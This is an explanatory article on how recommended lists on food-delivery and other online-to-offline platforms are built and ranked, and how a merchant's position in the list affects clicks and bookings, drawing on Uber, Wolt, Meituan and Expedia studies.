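# Recommended lists on online-to-offline platforms and their influence on what people buy

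## What online-to-offline platforms are and how people choose on them

An online-to-offline (O2O) platform is an app or website where people choose, and usually pay for, a local service that they receive or use in the physical world. The most familiar are food delivery platforms such as Meituan and Ele.me in China, Uber Eats and DoorDash in the United States, Wolt in Europe, Swiggy in India and iFood in Latin America. O2O platforms also include restaurant guides that take bookings, hotel sites such as Booking.com, and apps that sell haircuts or cinema tickets. The term "online-to-offline" comes from digital marketing, where it can mean almost any online prompt that brings a customer to a physical business. *Practitioners Versus Users* (Chen, Piao and colleagues, 2022), a study led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, uses it more narrowly, for platforms that sell everyday services such as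 eating, travel and entertainment. The businesses on an O2O platform are called its merchants.

Meituan, which sells both deliveries and services used on the spot, had 510.6 million paying users in 2020, according to Chen and colleagues. *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* reports that the company handles more than 60 million food-delivery orders a day, with over five million active couriers. China as a whole had 545 million food-delivery users in 2023, half of the country's internet users, according to Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2025) in *Cyber Food Swamps*. Uber's recommendation system has to handle hundreds of millions of customers and millions of stores, according to conference slides by an engineer at the company (Kurra (2024), *Embeddings @ Uber*). Food delivery is less common among Americans, but growing.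 EMARKETER's *Uber, DoorDash compete to become everyday shopping platforms* cites a 2026 Ipsos figure that 17% of Americans have food delivered at least once a week.

### An order, screen by screen

The recommended list on a delivery app is the home feed, a ranked list of merchants that appears on the first screen before the user types anything. The app already has an address and, for a returning customer, a history of orders. *Next-Gen Restaurant Recommendation with Generative Modeling and Real-Time Features* (Chen, Chen and Patel, 2026) describes the Uber Eats feed as a stack of carousels, which are rows of stores that scroll sideways. Each store's entry shows a rating, a delivery time and often a promotion such as free delivery. Some carousels show single dishes instead of restaurants, as Uber explained in an earlier post on its recommendation methods.

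iFood adds another layer. Its app displays themed collections of dishes and restaurants, and Granado, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood*, describe the program that selects which collections each user gets. A user on such a page therefore meets several orderings at once, that of the rows and that of the entries inside each row. The page need not hold still, either. *Interactive Recommendation System for Meituan Waimai* (2023), on Meituan's delivery app, describes an addition to the homepage that adjusts the recommended stores to the user's intention in real time.

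Icons below or beside the feed lead to categories such as pizza, breakfast and groceries or, on an app with a wider range, hotels and beauty salons. Tapping one opens a category page, another long list of merchants in an order set by the platform. The user narrows the choice without typing a query, so a category page still counts as a recommended list. Meituan also has a "Guess-you-like" page. *NEON* (2023), a paper on the company's system for predicting what users need, describes this page as a place for people with time to spare.

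Users can also start from the search box. As they type, the app suggests ways to complete the query and ranks these suggestions. Restaurant India's *Swiggy Deploys AI-Powered Search Ranking System to Improve Food Discovery* reports that Swiggy replaced its hand-tuned rules for this ranking with a machine-learning model. Once the user submits a query, the app shows a page of results.

On most of these pages, users can filter merchants by criteria such as price, cuisine, rating or delivery time. A filter removes some merchants from the list but leaves the rest in the platform's order, unless the user also changes the sorting, for example to nearest first.

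Tapping a merchant opens its page, with the menu or room types, photographs, reviews and fees. On Uber Eats, the menu may also include personalised suggestions. At checkout, the user confirms the address, sees the full price with delivery and service charges, and pays. The offline part begins after payment, sometimes months later for a hotel stay. In China, a food courier usually has 30 to 60 minutes to deliver an order within a range of a few kilometres, according to *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022).

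Few people go through all these screens every time. A regular customer can tap last week's restaurant at the top of the feed, repeat the order and pay in under a minute. They may never see the merchants further down the list.

### Recommendation and search

Recommended lists differ from search results in that the user hasn't typed a query, so the platform has to build the list from the data it has on the user and the moment: the address, the hour, and earlier clicks and orders. Search suits people who have already ruled out most options, such as someone who types "sushi", while recommendations suit people who are still undecided. In 2023 slides on Uber's search system, Yupeng Fu of Uber described customers using the feed as people who "don't necessarily know what they want" and who have on average more than a thousand restaurants or dishes to choose from when they open the app.

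Search results are also a ranked list. The older search method matches strings of letters, which works when the query and the menu use the same words. In *Evolution and Scale of Uber's Delivery Search Platform* (2025), Uber gives examples of where this fails. A customer may type "soda" when the menu says "soft drink", or "gf pizza" for gluten-free pizza, and "pan" means bread in Spanish but kitchenware in English. Uber's newer system turns the query and every store, dish and grocery item into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. It discards entries in the wrong place or of the wrong type, then finds those closest to the query, which other programs then rank.

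The systems behind the two routes overlap heavily. *Optimizing Search at Uber Eats* (Narayanan and Ramasamy, 2025), notes from a conference talk by two Uber engineers, describes a single infrastructure that supplies the home feed, search, search suggestions and advertisements, with an upper layer that handles both personalised re-ranking and bidding for promotions.

How much the platform's ranking affects people who search depends on what they search for. The ranking hardly matters to someone who types the exact name of a restaurant, but someone who types "pizza" in a large city still has to choose from dozens of pizzerias listed in the platform's order.

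### How these lists differ from film and product lists

Much of what researchers know about recommendation comes from studying films, music and goods sold by post. Recommended lists on O2O platforms differ from recommendations for those products in several ways that affect how people use them.

The merchants on these platforms are local. A streaming service can offer the same film to everyone in a country, but a restaurant can serve only people within its delivery range, which varies between restaurants. Using data from one of China's largest delivery platforms, Zhang and colleagues divided Beijing into 4,921 regions of roughly 1.2 by 0.6 kilometres and worked out which restaurants could deliver to each. Two people a short bus ride apart can have different options even before any personalisation. Kurra reports that Uber spent years training separate models for over a thousand cities before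 replacing them with a single global one.

The options also change from hour to hour, as kitchens close or fall behind, couriers run short in the rain, and hotels sell their last room. Kurra's slides give the example of a delivery limit of five miles at 5 p.m. and ten miles at 10 p.m. Swiggy describes a step in its recommendations for POP, its single-dish offer, that keeps only the items it can deliver when the customer opens the app. Unlike a film, a restaurant may be a worse choice when it is popular on a Friday night, since a rush of orders lengthens the wait for everyone who orders later.

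Purchases on online-to-offline (O2O) platforms are usually cheap and recurring. *To Combine or Not?* (2026) draws on 266,584 emailed receipts from 10,094 American users of four delivery apps between June 2019 and April 2022. The average order cost between $31 on Uber Eats and $37 on Postmates. Users of DoorDash, the busiest app, placed an average of 21 orders each on it. Across all four apps, the average was about 26 orders per person in 35 months, or less than one a month. The 850,000 Beijing users sampled by Zhang and colleagues ordered more often, averaging 50.3 orders each between January 2017 and May 2018, or about three a month, at an average price of some 58 yuan (then around nine US dollars). With so little at stake in each order, few people have reason to compare thirty restaurants carefully. Hotels are the exception among O2O services because they cost more and are booked less often,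 so findings about food delivery may not apply to them.

People order often on these platforms, so many of their orders are repeats. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Recommender for Its Purpose*, found that repeat orders were common in food-delivery data, for both users and stores, and that circumstances affected repeating and exploring differently. They built separate models for repeat and first-time orders, which together outperformed a range of existing methods on three real datasets. A delivery app has to make the usual Thai place easy to find and also show the user something new, and Chen and colleagues at Uber list the conflict between these goals among their unsolved problems. Film recommendation has less of this problem, since most people want a film they have not seen.

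Lastly, customers learn the quality only after paying, which makes these purchases what economists call experience goods. Films are experience goods too, but a subscriber who dislikes one can switch to another at no extra cost, and a buyer can return a jacket that does not fit. A diner cannot return a disappointing meal or recover the evening spent on it. Before the first order, the user has only photographs, reviews, a star rating and the merchant's place in the list to go on. After several orders from the same restaurant, the user's own experience is a much better guide, which is one reason to expect the list to matter most for unfamiliar merchants.

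### How many orders come from the list

Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua state that most people on O2O platforms depend on recommended lists to choose a merchant, although search is available. This claim is part of their description of the setting rather than a finding, and they give no percentage or source for it. Their study was based on interviews with 20 users and 10 practitioners, so it could not have measured how many people depend on the lists.

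DataFunTalk's *Evolution of Ele.me Recommendation Algorithms and Online Learning Practice*, a summary of a talk by Liu Jin, an algorithm specialist at Ele.me, attributes over 90% of the platform's orders to its recommendation system. The summary counts search as part of recommendation, along with the homepage and category pages, so the 90% includes orders from customers who typed in the name of a dumpling shop and bought from it. The figure is good evidence that nearly all orders on Ele.me passed through some list the platform had ranked, but it doesn't show whether people prefer the feed to the search box. It comes from a time when Ele.me was moving from simple models to deep learning, and the latest models in the summary date from 2017.

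No large O2O platform appears to have published an exact split between the two, though Uber has come closest in scattered statements. Kurra reports that the majority of all Uber Eats orders originate on the home feed, and most orders also come from the feed according to the notes on Narayanan and Ramasamy's talk. Kurra adds that 95% of users start on the feed, but this is less informative because the feed is what people see when they open the app. In an older post on how it interprets queries, Uber attributed most discovery on the app to its recommender system.

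Uber's search engineers wrote in a 2025 post that "a large share of orders" begin in the search bar, and that when search misses what a person meant, the person leaves or goes back to browsing. In a June job advertisement for its search team, Uber (2026) wrote that search "drives over a third of our business".

These statements are compatible. If "business" means orders, and if little changed between 2024 and 2026, the home feed accounts for more than half of Uber Eats orders but less than two thirds, which leaves a substantial share for search. This estimate is rough because "business" could mean revenue, or could include groceries, where people more often arrive with a particular item in mind. The sources are also slides and a recruiting text, written by teams with a strong incentive to stress the importance of their own screen. The numbers cover only Uber Eats. *Information Discovery in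 e-Commerce* (2024) cites a 2018 report that recommendations brought in the majority of both revenue and traffic on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. But Taobao has a catalogue of two billion items, so the result is weak evidence about how people choose lunch from nearby restaurants.

Kurra's slides also don't define "originate". If a user notices a Korean restaurant in the feed, then later types its name into the search box and orders, the order could be counted under either the feed or search. The same ambiguity arises when a search fails and the user orders after browsing instead.

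Even a perfect count of where orders start wouldn't measure how much people rely on the platform's recommendations. An order that begins on the home feed counts the same whether the user discovered the restaurant there or tapped the place where she orders every Friday. Repeat orders are common, so the second group is probably large, and those customers use the feed as a shortcut to a restaurant they had already chosen. The count also leaves out some reliance, because someone who searches for "pizza" and takes the first result relies on the platform's ranking about as much as someone who orders without searching.

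## How the recommended list is produced

An O2O platform has a fraction of a second to build the recommended list. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (Kurovski, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wolt completes 99% of its rankings within about 60 milliseconds. Comparing thousands of merchants in detail would take too long, so platforms usually work in stages, removing most merchants with quick, rough methods and scoring the rest with slower models. *RecoGEM* (2026), a paper on running newer kinds of recommendation system, describes this cascade as the industry's traditional design. An O2O platform typically finds the merchants that can serve the address, cuts them to a shortlist, predicts clicks and orders for each, and re-orders the result for variety and business rules.

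### Finding merchants that can serve the address

The first step selects stores based on logistics, without using the user's tastes. Wolt's system uses the address and time to find stores that are close enough, open and not overloaded, provided that couriers are available. Meituan's food-delivery team says there are usually hundreds to thousands of candidates, far fewer than on a shopping site.

Hotels have no delivery range, so Meituan has to estimate how far from a given point a guest will stay. *MT-STAR* (Mo, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel system that measures distance from a landmark the user has searched for, or from the user's location if there was no search. During training, the system estimates a reasonable range from the hotels that people clicked or booked in similar places and at similar times.

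Out-of-date information can cause errors here. A restaurant that has stopped cooking but is still marked as open takes up a place in the list, and an order from it ends in a cancellation. Wrongly excluding a restaurant as out of range is harder to notice, because the user never learns that it was an option, and no later step can bring it back.

### Cutting the candidates to a shortlist

The platform first uses the user's history in the second step. A common method, which Meituan adopted for food delivery, is the two-tower model. One neural network turns the user's history and present situation into a list of numbers, and another produces a list for each merchant. The model compares these lists to find matches, as Uber's newer search system does with a query instead of the user's history and situation. Because the two networks are separate, the platform can calculate the merchants' numbers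 in advance, which makes the comparison fast. Meituan also uses other methods, including a search for merchants similar to those the user already likes.

A fast method can miss the merchant a user wants. Mo and colleagues tested a standard model of this type on a day of requests to Meituan's hotel list. Its top 30 candidates included only 65% of the hotels that users went on to order, and its top 100 included only 69%. A live system probably misses fewer, because it pools candidates from several methods.

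Alipay, a Chinese payment app whose feed also offers local services, takes a different shortcut. *COUPA* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the app first ranks a few dozen channels, such as food delivery and travel, without looking at their contents. It then fetches the contents of the top five and ranks those channels again. If food delivery comes sixth in the first round, the user's favourite noodle shop cannot appear, however large its discount that day.

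Some platforms no longer make a shortlist first. Wolt's previous system used a simple model for a first pass and a more detailed one for a second, but its new system scores every available store in a single pass.

### Predicting clicks and orders

At the third step, the ranking model estimates how likely the user is to tap each merchant and then to order from it. Platforms train these models on past impressions, clicks and orders, together with data on the merchant and the moment. Suppose three restaurants, A, B and C, have reached this step with the following estimates:

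| Restaurant | Probability of a click | Probability of an order after a click | Probability of an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. A platform that ranks by clicks puts B first, while one that ranks by orders puts A first. B might have better photographs, and A might have a menu that more people like once they open it.

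Real probabilities are usually lower. *Recommending for a Three-Sided Food Delivery Marketplace*, a manuscript about the homepage of a large delivery platform, uses a sample of about 600 million impressions and 11 million orders from two weeks in May 2019, or fewer than two orders per hundred impressions.

Small errors in the estimates can change the order of the list. If only 24% of the people who tap A go on to order, A's true probability of an order is 0.048, and B should be first. Estimates are least reliable for restaurants with few past impressions. The training data also reflect earlier lists, since people click more on merchants near the top. An order also doesn't show that the meal was good. *Recommending for a Three-Sided Food Delivery Marketplace* warns that ranking by conversion alone can favour food that looks better than it tastes.

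### Wolt's ranking model

Wolt's current ranking model, the Universal Venue Ranker, has two parts. The first is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes a sequence, in this case the customer's past orders, by relating its items to one another. For each order, the network receives the store, the type of product, the hour, the weekday, the week of the year, the time since the order, and the delivery area, a hexagon of about 0.74 square kilometres. In training, Wolt hides the store in the customer's latest order, and the network has to predict it from the rest. The network outputs a score for every store in the country.

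The second part is a set of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. Their many inputs include the transformer's score for a store, the store's rating, conversion rate and menu size, the distance and price of delivery, and the customer's recent clicks on that store. Wolt trains the trees on four weeks of sessions that ended in an order, using only the stores that appeared on the customer's screen. It keeps a separate model for each of its 30 countries and retrains them all daily, mainly so that new stores enter the system.

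Repeat orders are easier to predict than first-time ones, so a model trained only to maximise accuracy tends to favour stores the customer already knows. To counter this, Kurovski and colleagues gave errors on first-time orders more weight in training than errors on repeat orders, and they increased that weight in V2, the second version of the model. They also used label smoothing, which gives every store a small share of the credit in training so that the network doesn't assign too much probability to a single store.

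To test the model offline, they took a day of past sessions and checked how high it would have placed the store that the customer ordered from. Each session scores 1 if that store comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/10 if it comes tenth, and the average of these scores is called the mean reciprocal rank. The changes below are relative to Wolt's previous system.

| Country | V1, first-time orders | V1, reorders | V2, first-time orders | V2, reorders |
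|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | +19.7% | +5.0% | +30.3% | −12.5% |
| Greece | +17.6% | −5.0% | +22.3% | −7.8% |
| Germany | +19.8% | −11.4% | +29.0% | −27.3% |
| Finland | +7.5% | +11.2% | +12.5% | +6.7% |
| Hungary | +7.7% | +9.4% | +14.3% | −1.4% |
| Denmark | +9.0% | +7.6% | +14.5% | −5.8% |

V2 ranked first-time choices 12 to 30% better than the old system but ranked reorders worse in five of the six countries. The team would accept a loss of up to 15% on reorders, but no setting stayed within that limit in Germany. The individual figures are approximate because repeated training runs in one country varied by about 10 to 30% of the size of the gains.

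Kurovski and colleagues then ran live tests in which half of the users got the new ranking. V1 ran for two weeks in Wolt's ten largest countries. It raised the merchant trial rate, which tracks first orders from a store, by 5.5% and overall conversion by 0.16%. V2, tested against V1, raised the trial rate by another 0.45%. A third version, which also covers shops, raised the trial rate in retail by 1.31%. Neither of these later versions changed conversion significantly.

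The live gain of 5.5% therefore came from V1, which had improved reorders in four of the six countries. It is weak evidence on whether V2's stronger push towards new stores is harmless. V2's own test is better evidence, but its conversion figure combines people trying something new with people looking for their usual restaurant. If the second group had to scroll further but still ordered, the figure would not have changed. Wolt's release rules also give first-time orders priority over reorders. A new model must clearly beat a simple benchmark on first-time orders before it can go live, but a poor result on reorders only triggers a warning.

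The model also uses purchase histories that are up to a day out of date, so a customer who had pizza for lunch may find pizza at the top of the list again in the evening.

### Demand that changes over time

Alipay's COUPA is a ranking system built around the timing of demand. Xie and colleagues examined how long after a first purchase people bought again in the same category. Hot pot purchases peaked every 24 hours, with higher peaks after one week and two weeks. Coffee purchases peaked after 24 hours and then fell sharply. A model based only on which categories a user likes would miss this difference in timing.

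COUPA represents the time since each past click as a set of waves with different periods. Gaps of 7 and 14 days fall at the same point on a weekly wave, so the model can treat them as similar, whereas a plain count of days would show only that one is twice the other. An attention mechanism then sets how much each past click counts when the system scores a given item.

The system uses these weighted clicks to estimate an intensity, the rate at which the user is likely to choose the item at a given moment. In many earlier models, the influence of a past event grows or fades along a fixed curve. COUPA instead uses a neural network to estimate the running total of the intensity, and the slope of that total gives the current rate. The rate can therefore rise and fall repeatedly, as it does for hot pot.

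Timing helps only if the data are fresh. Alipay combines a 90-day click history, which can be days out of date, with a record of the last two days that lags by tens of seconds. The user's phone adds a record of the last three hours that lags by only seconds.

In a week-long live test, COUPA raised the click-through rate by 3.7% in food delivery and 5.6% in travel. COUPA also corrects for position in the list, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from timing. Xie and colleagues tested the timing part alone on past data. It scored 0.778 at telling clicked from unclicked food-delivery items, against 0.770 for the best existing method, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are gains in clicks, and as restaurant B shows, the merchant with the most clicks may not get the most orders.

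### Several goals in one score

A platform may design its list to serve goals beyond the next order. The manuscript on the three-sided marketplace presents MOHR (multi-objective hierarchical recommender), a system that weighs the interests of diners, restaurants and couriers. The manuscript does not name the platform, but Blumberg (2024), in *A Better Way to Make the Recommendations That Power Popular Platforms*, identifies it as Uber Eats, where the researcher Yuyan Wang worked on recommendations from 2019.

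MOHR makes four estimates for each restaurant:

- *c*, the probability that the customer orders
- *b*, the value of the order if there is one
- *r*, the probability that a customer who orders will do so again on the platform within 14 days
- *f*, the system's uncertainty about the restaurant's conversion rate, which is high for new restaurants

It then combines them into one score:

score = *c* + λ_b × *c* × *b* + λ_r × *c* × *r* + λ_f × *f*

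The three λs are weights that the platform chooses. The formula multiplies *b* and *r* by *c* because the value of an order and a return visit count only if the customer orders.

Suppose the average order is $20 at restaurant A and $30 at restaurant B, and the platform uses only *c* and *b*. When λ_b is 0.01, A scores 0.072 and B scores 0.065, so A ranks first. The scores are equal when λ_b is about 0.033. When λ_b is 0.05, A scores 0.120 and B scores 0.125, so B ranks above A even though people are less likely to order from it.

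The uncertainty term gives new restaurants a chance to be seen. Suppose C has just joined, and the platform starts with a rough guess that one impression in 20 will lead to an order. If that guess carries as much weight as 20 real impressions, C's uncertainty is about 0.048. For A, after 10,000 impressions, it is about 0.002. With a λ_f of 1 and the other two weights at zero, C scores 0.078 and A 0.062, so C goes first. The advantage shrinks as C collects impressions. Only the last 120 days count, so an older restaurant that is no longer shown eventually gets another chance to be seen.

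MOHR also has to compare single restaurants with carousels. It assumes that a customer looks at the restaurants in a carousel one at a time and, after each, orders, moves on or gives up. If A, B and C form a carousel, and 80% of customers who don't order from one restaurant move on to the next, the chance of an order from the carousel is 0.06 + 0.038 + 0.017, or about 0.115. The platform can then rank the carousel against a single restaurant on the same scale. iFood also scores its rows as sets, and Granado and colleagues found that tailoring content to groups of users raised homepage conversion by 1.06%.

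Uber Eats tested MOHR on 2% of its customers worldwide for 28 days in June 2019. Conversion and average order value each rose by 0.5%, and the share of customers who ordered again within 14 days rose by 0.7%. According to the manuscript, the combined gain was worth $1.5 million a week in gross bookings, the total value of orders. Ranking carousels and restaurants jointly for conversion alone had raised conversion by 1.5%, so the platform gave up some immediate orders to pursue the other goals.

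New restaurants gained the most. Their share of impressions rose by 150% and their share of orders by 108%. Each impression of a new restaurant therefore led to about 17% fewer orders, relative to the platform's average. Some decline is expected when a platform shows restaurants it knows little about, and overall conversion did not fall.

Uber Eats also tried giving order value a very large weight, which filled the homepage with expensive restaurants. Customers used search 2.1% more often, and retention of new customers fell 2.7%. MOHR has no separate goal for couriers, the third side of the marketplace. The manuscript counts higher order values as a benefit to them, but the tests did not measure their earnings or waiting times.

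### Re-ordering for variety

In the final step, the platform considers the list as a whole. If it sorted merchants by their individual scores alone, a user who likes burgers might see ten familiar burger restaurants in a row. Some of the users Chen and colleagues interviewed in China complained of this kind of repetition. But users who had noticed a wider range of categories in their lists sometimes found the lists messy, and several wanted novelty only within their interests.

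Meituan's food-delivery team has worked on the problem since 2022. It defines a novel merchant as one that the user has not seen or ordered from recently but would buy from if the app recommended it. "Recently" can mean no impression in 7 days, no click in 30 days or no order in 90 days, so a restaurant that the user liked last year can count as novel. Whether the user would buy matters more than whether the merchant is unfamiliar, because it is easy to fill a list with unfamiliar restaurants that nobody wants. The platform can't observe in advance what a user would buy, so it has to predict it.

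A shopping site can simply hide what a customer has already seen. Meituan rejected this for food delivery because there are too few restaurants within range and people order too often. It changed each stage of the process instead:

- The shortlist gained a separate search for novel merchants.
- The ranking model gained new inputs, including signs that the user had disliked something, and a penalty for poor predictions about novel merchants.
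- The final score became a weighted sum of predicted clicks, predicted conversions and novelty, with weights that differ between users.
- A further program learned by trial and error where in the list to insert novel merchants.

The app can also insert a novel merchant in real time after the user returns from another merchant's page.

Meituan reports that the share of novel merchants among the first ten places rose by 19%, and their share of orders by 25%. Good ratings for these merchants rose by 7%, and bad experiences reported by users fell by 18%. Orders rose more than impressions, which suggests that the system became better at choosing novel merchants that people liked. The team accepted a change only if it lowered their main measure of sales efficiency by no more than 0.5%. The results therefore show how much novelty Meituan could add with almost no loss of sales efficiency, which may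 be less than users would want.

### Generative rankers

Since 2025, several platforms have replaced parts of this process with generative models, which borrow methods from the language models behind chatbots. A conventional ranking model scores each merchant in a given set. According to *RecoGEM*, a generative model instead takes the user's context and produces the identifiers of the items to recommend, much as a language model produces words.

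Companies use the label "generative" loosely. *TGR* (2026), a report on one company's recommendation systems, distinguishes models that produce the whole list from "generative-paradigm ranking", which has the architecture of a language model but still scores each item. *GCRank* (2026), a paper on ranking takeaway restaurants, similarly says that MTGR, an earlier generative-style model, still works essentially as a conventional scorer.

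*Next-Scale Generative Reranking* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-ranker that constructs lists for Meituan's food-delivery platform. It takes the 20 merchants with the best individual scores and looks for the best order to show them in. Merchants affect each other's chances of being clicked, since a pizzeria may get fewer clicks beside a better pizzeria. But 20 merchants can appear in about 2.4 quintillion orders, too many to check one by one.

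The re-ranker avoids this by sorting the merchants into the top and bottom halves of the list, then splitting each half again until every merchant has a place. Before each split, it estimates whether the merchants in each pair compete, help each other or have no effect on each other. When two merchants compete, the stronger one pulls down the weaker one.

Suppose A and B are both pizzerias, C sells noodles, and D is the restaurant least likely to get an order. Sorting by the probability of an order gives A, B, C, D. If A takes most of B's customers when the two appear together, the first split might put A and C in the top half and B and D in the bottom half. The next split would put A ahead of C and B ahead of D, giving A, C, B, D.

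Meituan trains the re-ranker using a second model, the evaluator, which has learned from past lists to predict how users respond to each merchant, given its position and the merchants around it. The company varies a list from the re-ranker by swapping two merchants or bringing in another candidate. The evaluator scores the original and the variations, and the re-ranker learns to favour the changes that raised the score. The quality of the re-ranker's lists is therefore limited by the accuracy of the evaluator's predictions.

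Wang and colleagues tested the re-ranker on 30% of the traffic for eight weeks from August 2025. Clicks per impression rose by 2.89% and the value of sales by 3.15% compared with an older system, which checked every possible arrangement of merchants but could handle only eight merchants (40,320 arrangements). When the new re-ranker was also limited to eight merchants, it did slightly worse than the old system, and sales fell by 1%. Its advantage therefore came from handling more merchants at once.

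Meituan's hotel system, MT-STAR, uses a generative model to produce its shortlist. Each hotel has a four-part code, and hotels that are near each other or attract the same customers tend to share the first parts. The model generates codes one part at a time and keeps only the 100 most likely partial codes, so it can lose a suitable hotel if the first part of that hotel's code seems unlikely.

In the test on past requests, MT-STAR's top 30 included 88% of the hotels that users ordered, compared with 65% for the two-tower model. MT-STAR can suggest hotels that are too far away. Penalising these in training cut their share of the top 30 from 6.43% to 2.57%, although a simple distance filter worked about as well. In the live test, orders rose by 1.74% and the share of visitors who booked rose by 0.26%. Mo and colleagues report that hotels supplied by MT-STAR now receive over 97% of the orders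 from the first five positions in the list, but a separate ranking model still decides where each hotel appears.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has gone further with OneLoc, which recommends videos that promote nearby stores. In *OneLoc*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a single model that replaces both the shortlist and the ranking. Training rewards the model separately for choosing stores close to the user and for choosing videos likely to lead to large sales. In a one-week test on 10% of traffic, orders rose by 18% and the value of sales by 21%. These gains are far larger than those at Meituan, but people scrolling through videos haven't necessarily come to buy anything, so a similar model might raise sales much less on a list of restaurants. OneLoc still uses a conventional model to estimate each video's sales value and fixed rules to filter the results before they reach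 the user.

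## How position in the list changes what people look at and buy

The position effect is the change in clicks or orders caused by a merchant's place in the list. It is hard to measure because platforms try to put the merchants users are most likely to order from at the top, so those merchants would probably get more orders even if every user read the whole list with equal care.

*买曝光、刷好评、“砸钱”探店* (Xian, 2026), a Beijing News report on small restaurants, describes a noodle shop in Chengdu that was losing customers. A regular told the owner that the shop had a rating of only 3.6 on a local-services platform and appeared several pages down the recommended list. A new franchise 50 metres away, with a rating of 4.8 and many promotional videos, was busy every day. The noodle shop may have lost customers because few people scrolled that far. But its low rating may also have put off people who did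 see it, and the videos may have drawn diners who never opened the list.

To measure the effect of position alone, a platform has to vary the ranking for reasons unrelated to the merchants. The simplest way is to shuffle the list at random for some users. Each merchant, good or bad, is then equally likely to appear in any position, so if the top position gets more orders, position must be the cause. Uber Eats and the hotel site Expedia have both run such tests.

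### The examination model

Uber (2023) explains the position effect with what it calls an examination model. An impression means only that the app displayed a store on the screen. An examination happens when the user considers the store as somewhere to order from, perhaps by looking at its name, photograph or type of food. The user doesn't have to tap anything. Since nobody orders from a store without considering it, the probability of an order has two factors:

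P(order) = P(examination) × P(order given examination)

The first factor depends on where the store appears, and the second on how well it suits the user.

Suppose two restaurants are equally good, so that 5% of the people who examine either one order from it. The first is at the top of the list, where everyone examines it. The second is further down, where only 30% of people do. After 1,000 impressions each, the first has 50 orders, a conversion rate of 5%, and the second has 15, a rate of 1.5%. Anyone who judged them by conversion rate would conclude that the first was more than three times as good.

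A better restaurant can also get fewer orders than a worse one in this way. If 10% of the people who examined the restaurant lower in the list ordered from it, its conversion rate would still be only 3%. About 17% of them would have to order for it to match the restaurant at the top.

The platform records impressions and orders, but it can't observe whether users examine a restaurant. A conversion rate of 1.5% could come from a good restaurant that few people examine or a poor one that everybody examines. Shuffling the list solves part of this problem. If restaurants convert at 5% on average in first place and 1.5% in tenth place when the order is random, people are 30% as likely to examine the tenth place as the first. The platform still can't work out what share of users examine the tenth restaurant, because the conversion rates would be the same if examination were half as likely in both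 places and people were twice as likely to order after examining.

Uber gives two main reasons why people are less likely to examine stores further down the list. They tend to read from top to bottom and are much less likely to keep looking once they find a suitable store, and they pay less attention as they scroll. Stopping to order would cause only a gentle decline on its own. If 5% of the people who examined each restaurant ordered from it and the rest went on to the next, 63% would still reach the tenth. For only 30% to reach it, many people would have to lose interest, leave the app or turn to the search box without ordering.

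The model is a simplification because the chance that someone examines a store also depends on the stores around it. A user who sees their favourite restaurant in third place may never look at the fourth, while a user who dislikes the first three may keep scrolling. Uber described this influence as a separate bias that it had not yet addressed.

### Shuffled feeds on Uber Eats

To measure the position effect, Uber randomly rearranged the stores in a large part of the home feed for a small percentage of its traffic. This made the stores in each position equally relevant to users on average, so conversion rates would have been the same in every position if position had no effect. Instead, users clearly favoured the stores at the top. The test is good evidence that position matters on a food-delivery feed, but it gives little indication of how much, because Uber calls the effect significant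 without stating its size.

The strength of the effect of a store's position differed between operating systems and depended on whether the store appeared on its own or in a carousel. Uber attributes this to differences in layout, which change how people perceive a store's vertical position and how willing they are to give it attention. Uber concluded that a single correction for position might not be enough, and used these findings to build a corrected ranking model.

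Uber shuffled only stores that its system had already rated as highly relevant to the user, so the company expected the test to do little harm. The results show how position affects orders among relevant stores, but not how many orders an unsuitable restaurant would get at the top of the feed. Like Wolt's conversion figures, they also combine people who will scroll to find their usual restaurant with people who are undecided, so the effect on undecided users is probably larger than the average.

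### The Expedia experiment

For a competition to improve how it ranked hotels, the online travel agent Expedia released data on hotel searches made between November 2012 and June 2013. In 31% of the searches, the hotels were listed in random order. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) used 166,036 of these searches to study how a hotel's position in the list affects whether people click on it and book it.

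Expedia users first entered a destination and dates. The site then listed hotels with their prices, star ratings and review scores, with an average of 27 hotels on the first page. Users could click on a hotel to open its page, where they could book it. Although this is a list of search results, a destination and dates leave users almost as much to decide as a category page on a delivery app does.

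Ursu compared hotels at different positions in the randomly ordered lists, controlling for price, quality and destination. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, from hotels in 21st place or lower.

| Place in the random list | Probability of a click | Probability of a booking after a click |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | +6.2 | +0.01 |
| 6–10 | +2.7 | −0.12 |
| 11–15 | +1.4 | −0.14 |
| 16–20 | +0.8 | −0.20 |

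A hotel's position in the list had a large effect on whether people opened it, but none of the differences in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. About 7% of clicks in the random lists led to a booking. For the first five positions, the estimates are precise enough that a difference of more than about 0.6 percentage points is unlikely. Hotels near the top still got more bookings overall because more people opened them.

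When Expedia chose the order, by contrast, hotels near the top got more bookings per click as well as more clicks. The random lists suggest that the extra bookings per click came from the hotels themselves, since Expedia had put the ones that suited people best near the top. Without the random lists, a researcher might conclude that a high place makes people more willing to book a hotel they have already opened.

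The result on bookings has a weakness because Expedia randomised the order of the hotels but users chose which ones to click. Someone who scrolls down to the 25th hotel and opens it may be keener to book than someone who clicks on the first, and this could hide a real effect of position on bookings. The data also include only searches with at least one click, and overrepresent those that ended in a booking. Ursu argues that this selection doesn't distort comparisons between positions, though it means the results may not apply to everyone who saw a randomly ordered list.

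People might click more at the top of the list because it takes less effort or because they expect the best hotels to come first. Ursu tested these explanations using Expedia's advertisements, which offered an unnamed hotel at a discount and filled positions 5, 11, 17 and 23 in most searches. An advertisement in fifth position pushes the fifth-ranked hotel down to sixth position without changing its rank. If users cared only about rank, they should have been just as likely to click on the hotel there. They were less likely to, which supports the effort explanation. The test isn't perfect, because the advertisement might also have distracted people from the hotel below it.

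### What the figure of $1.92 measures

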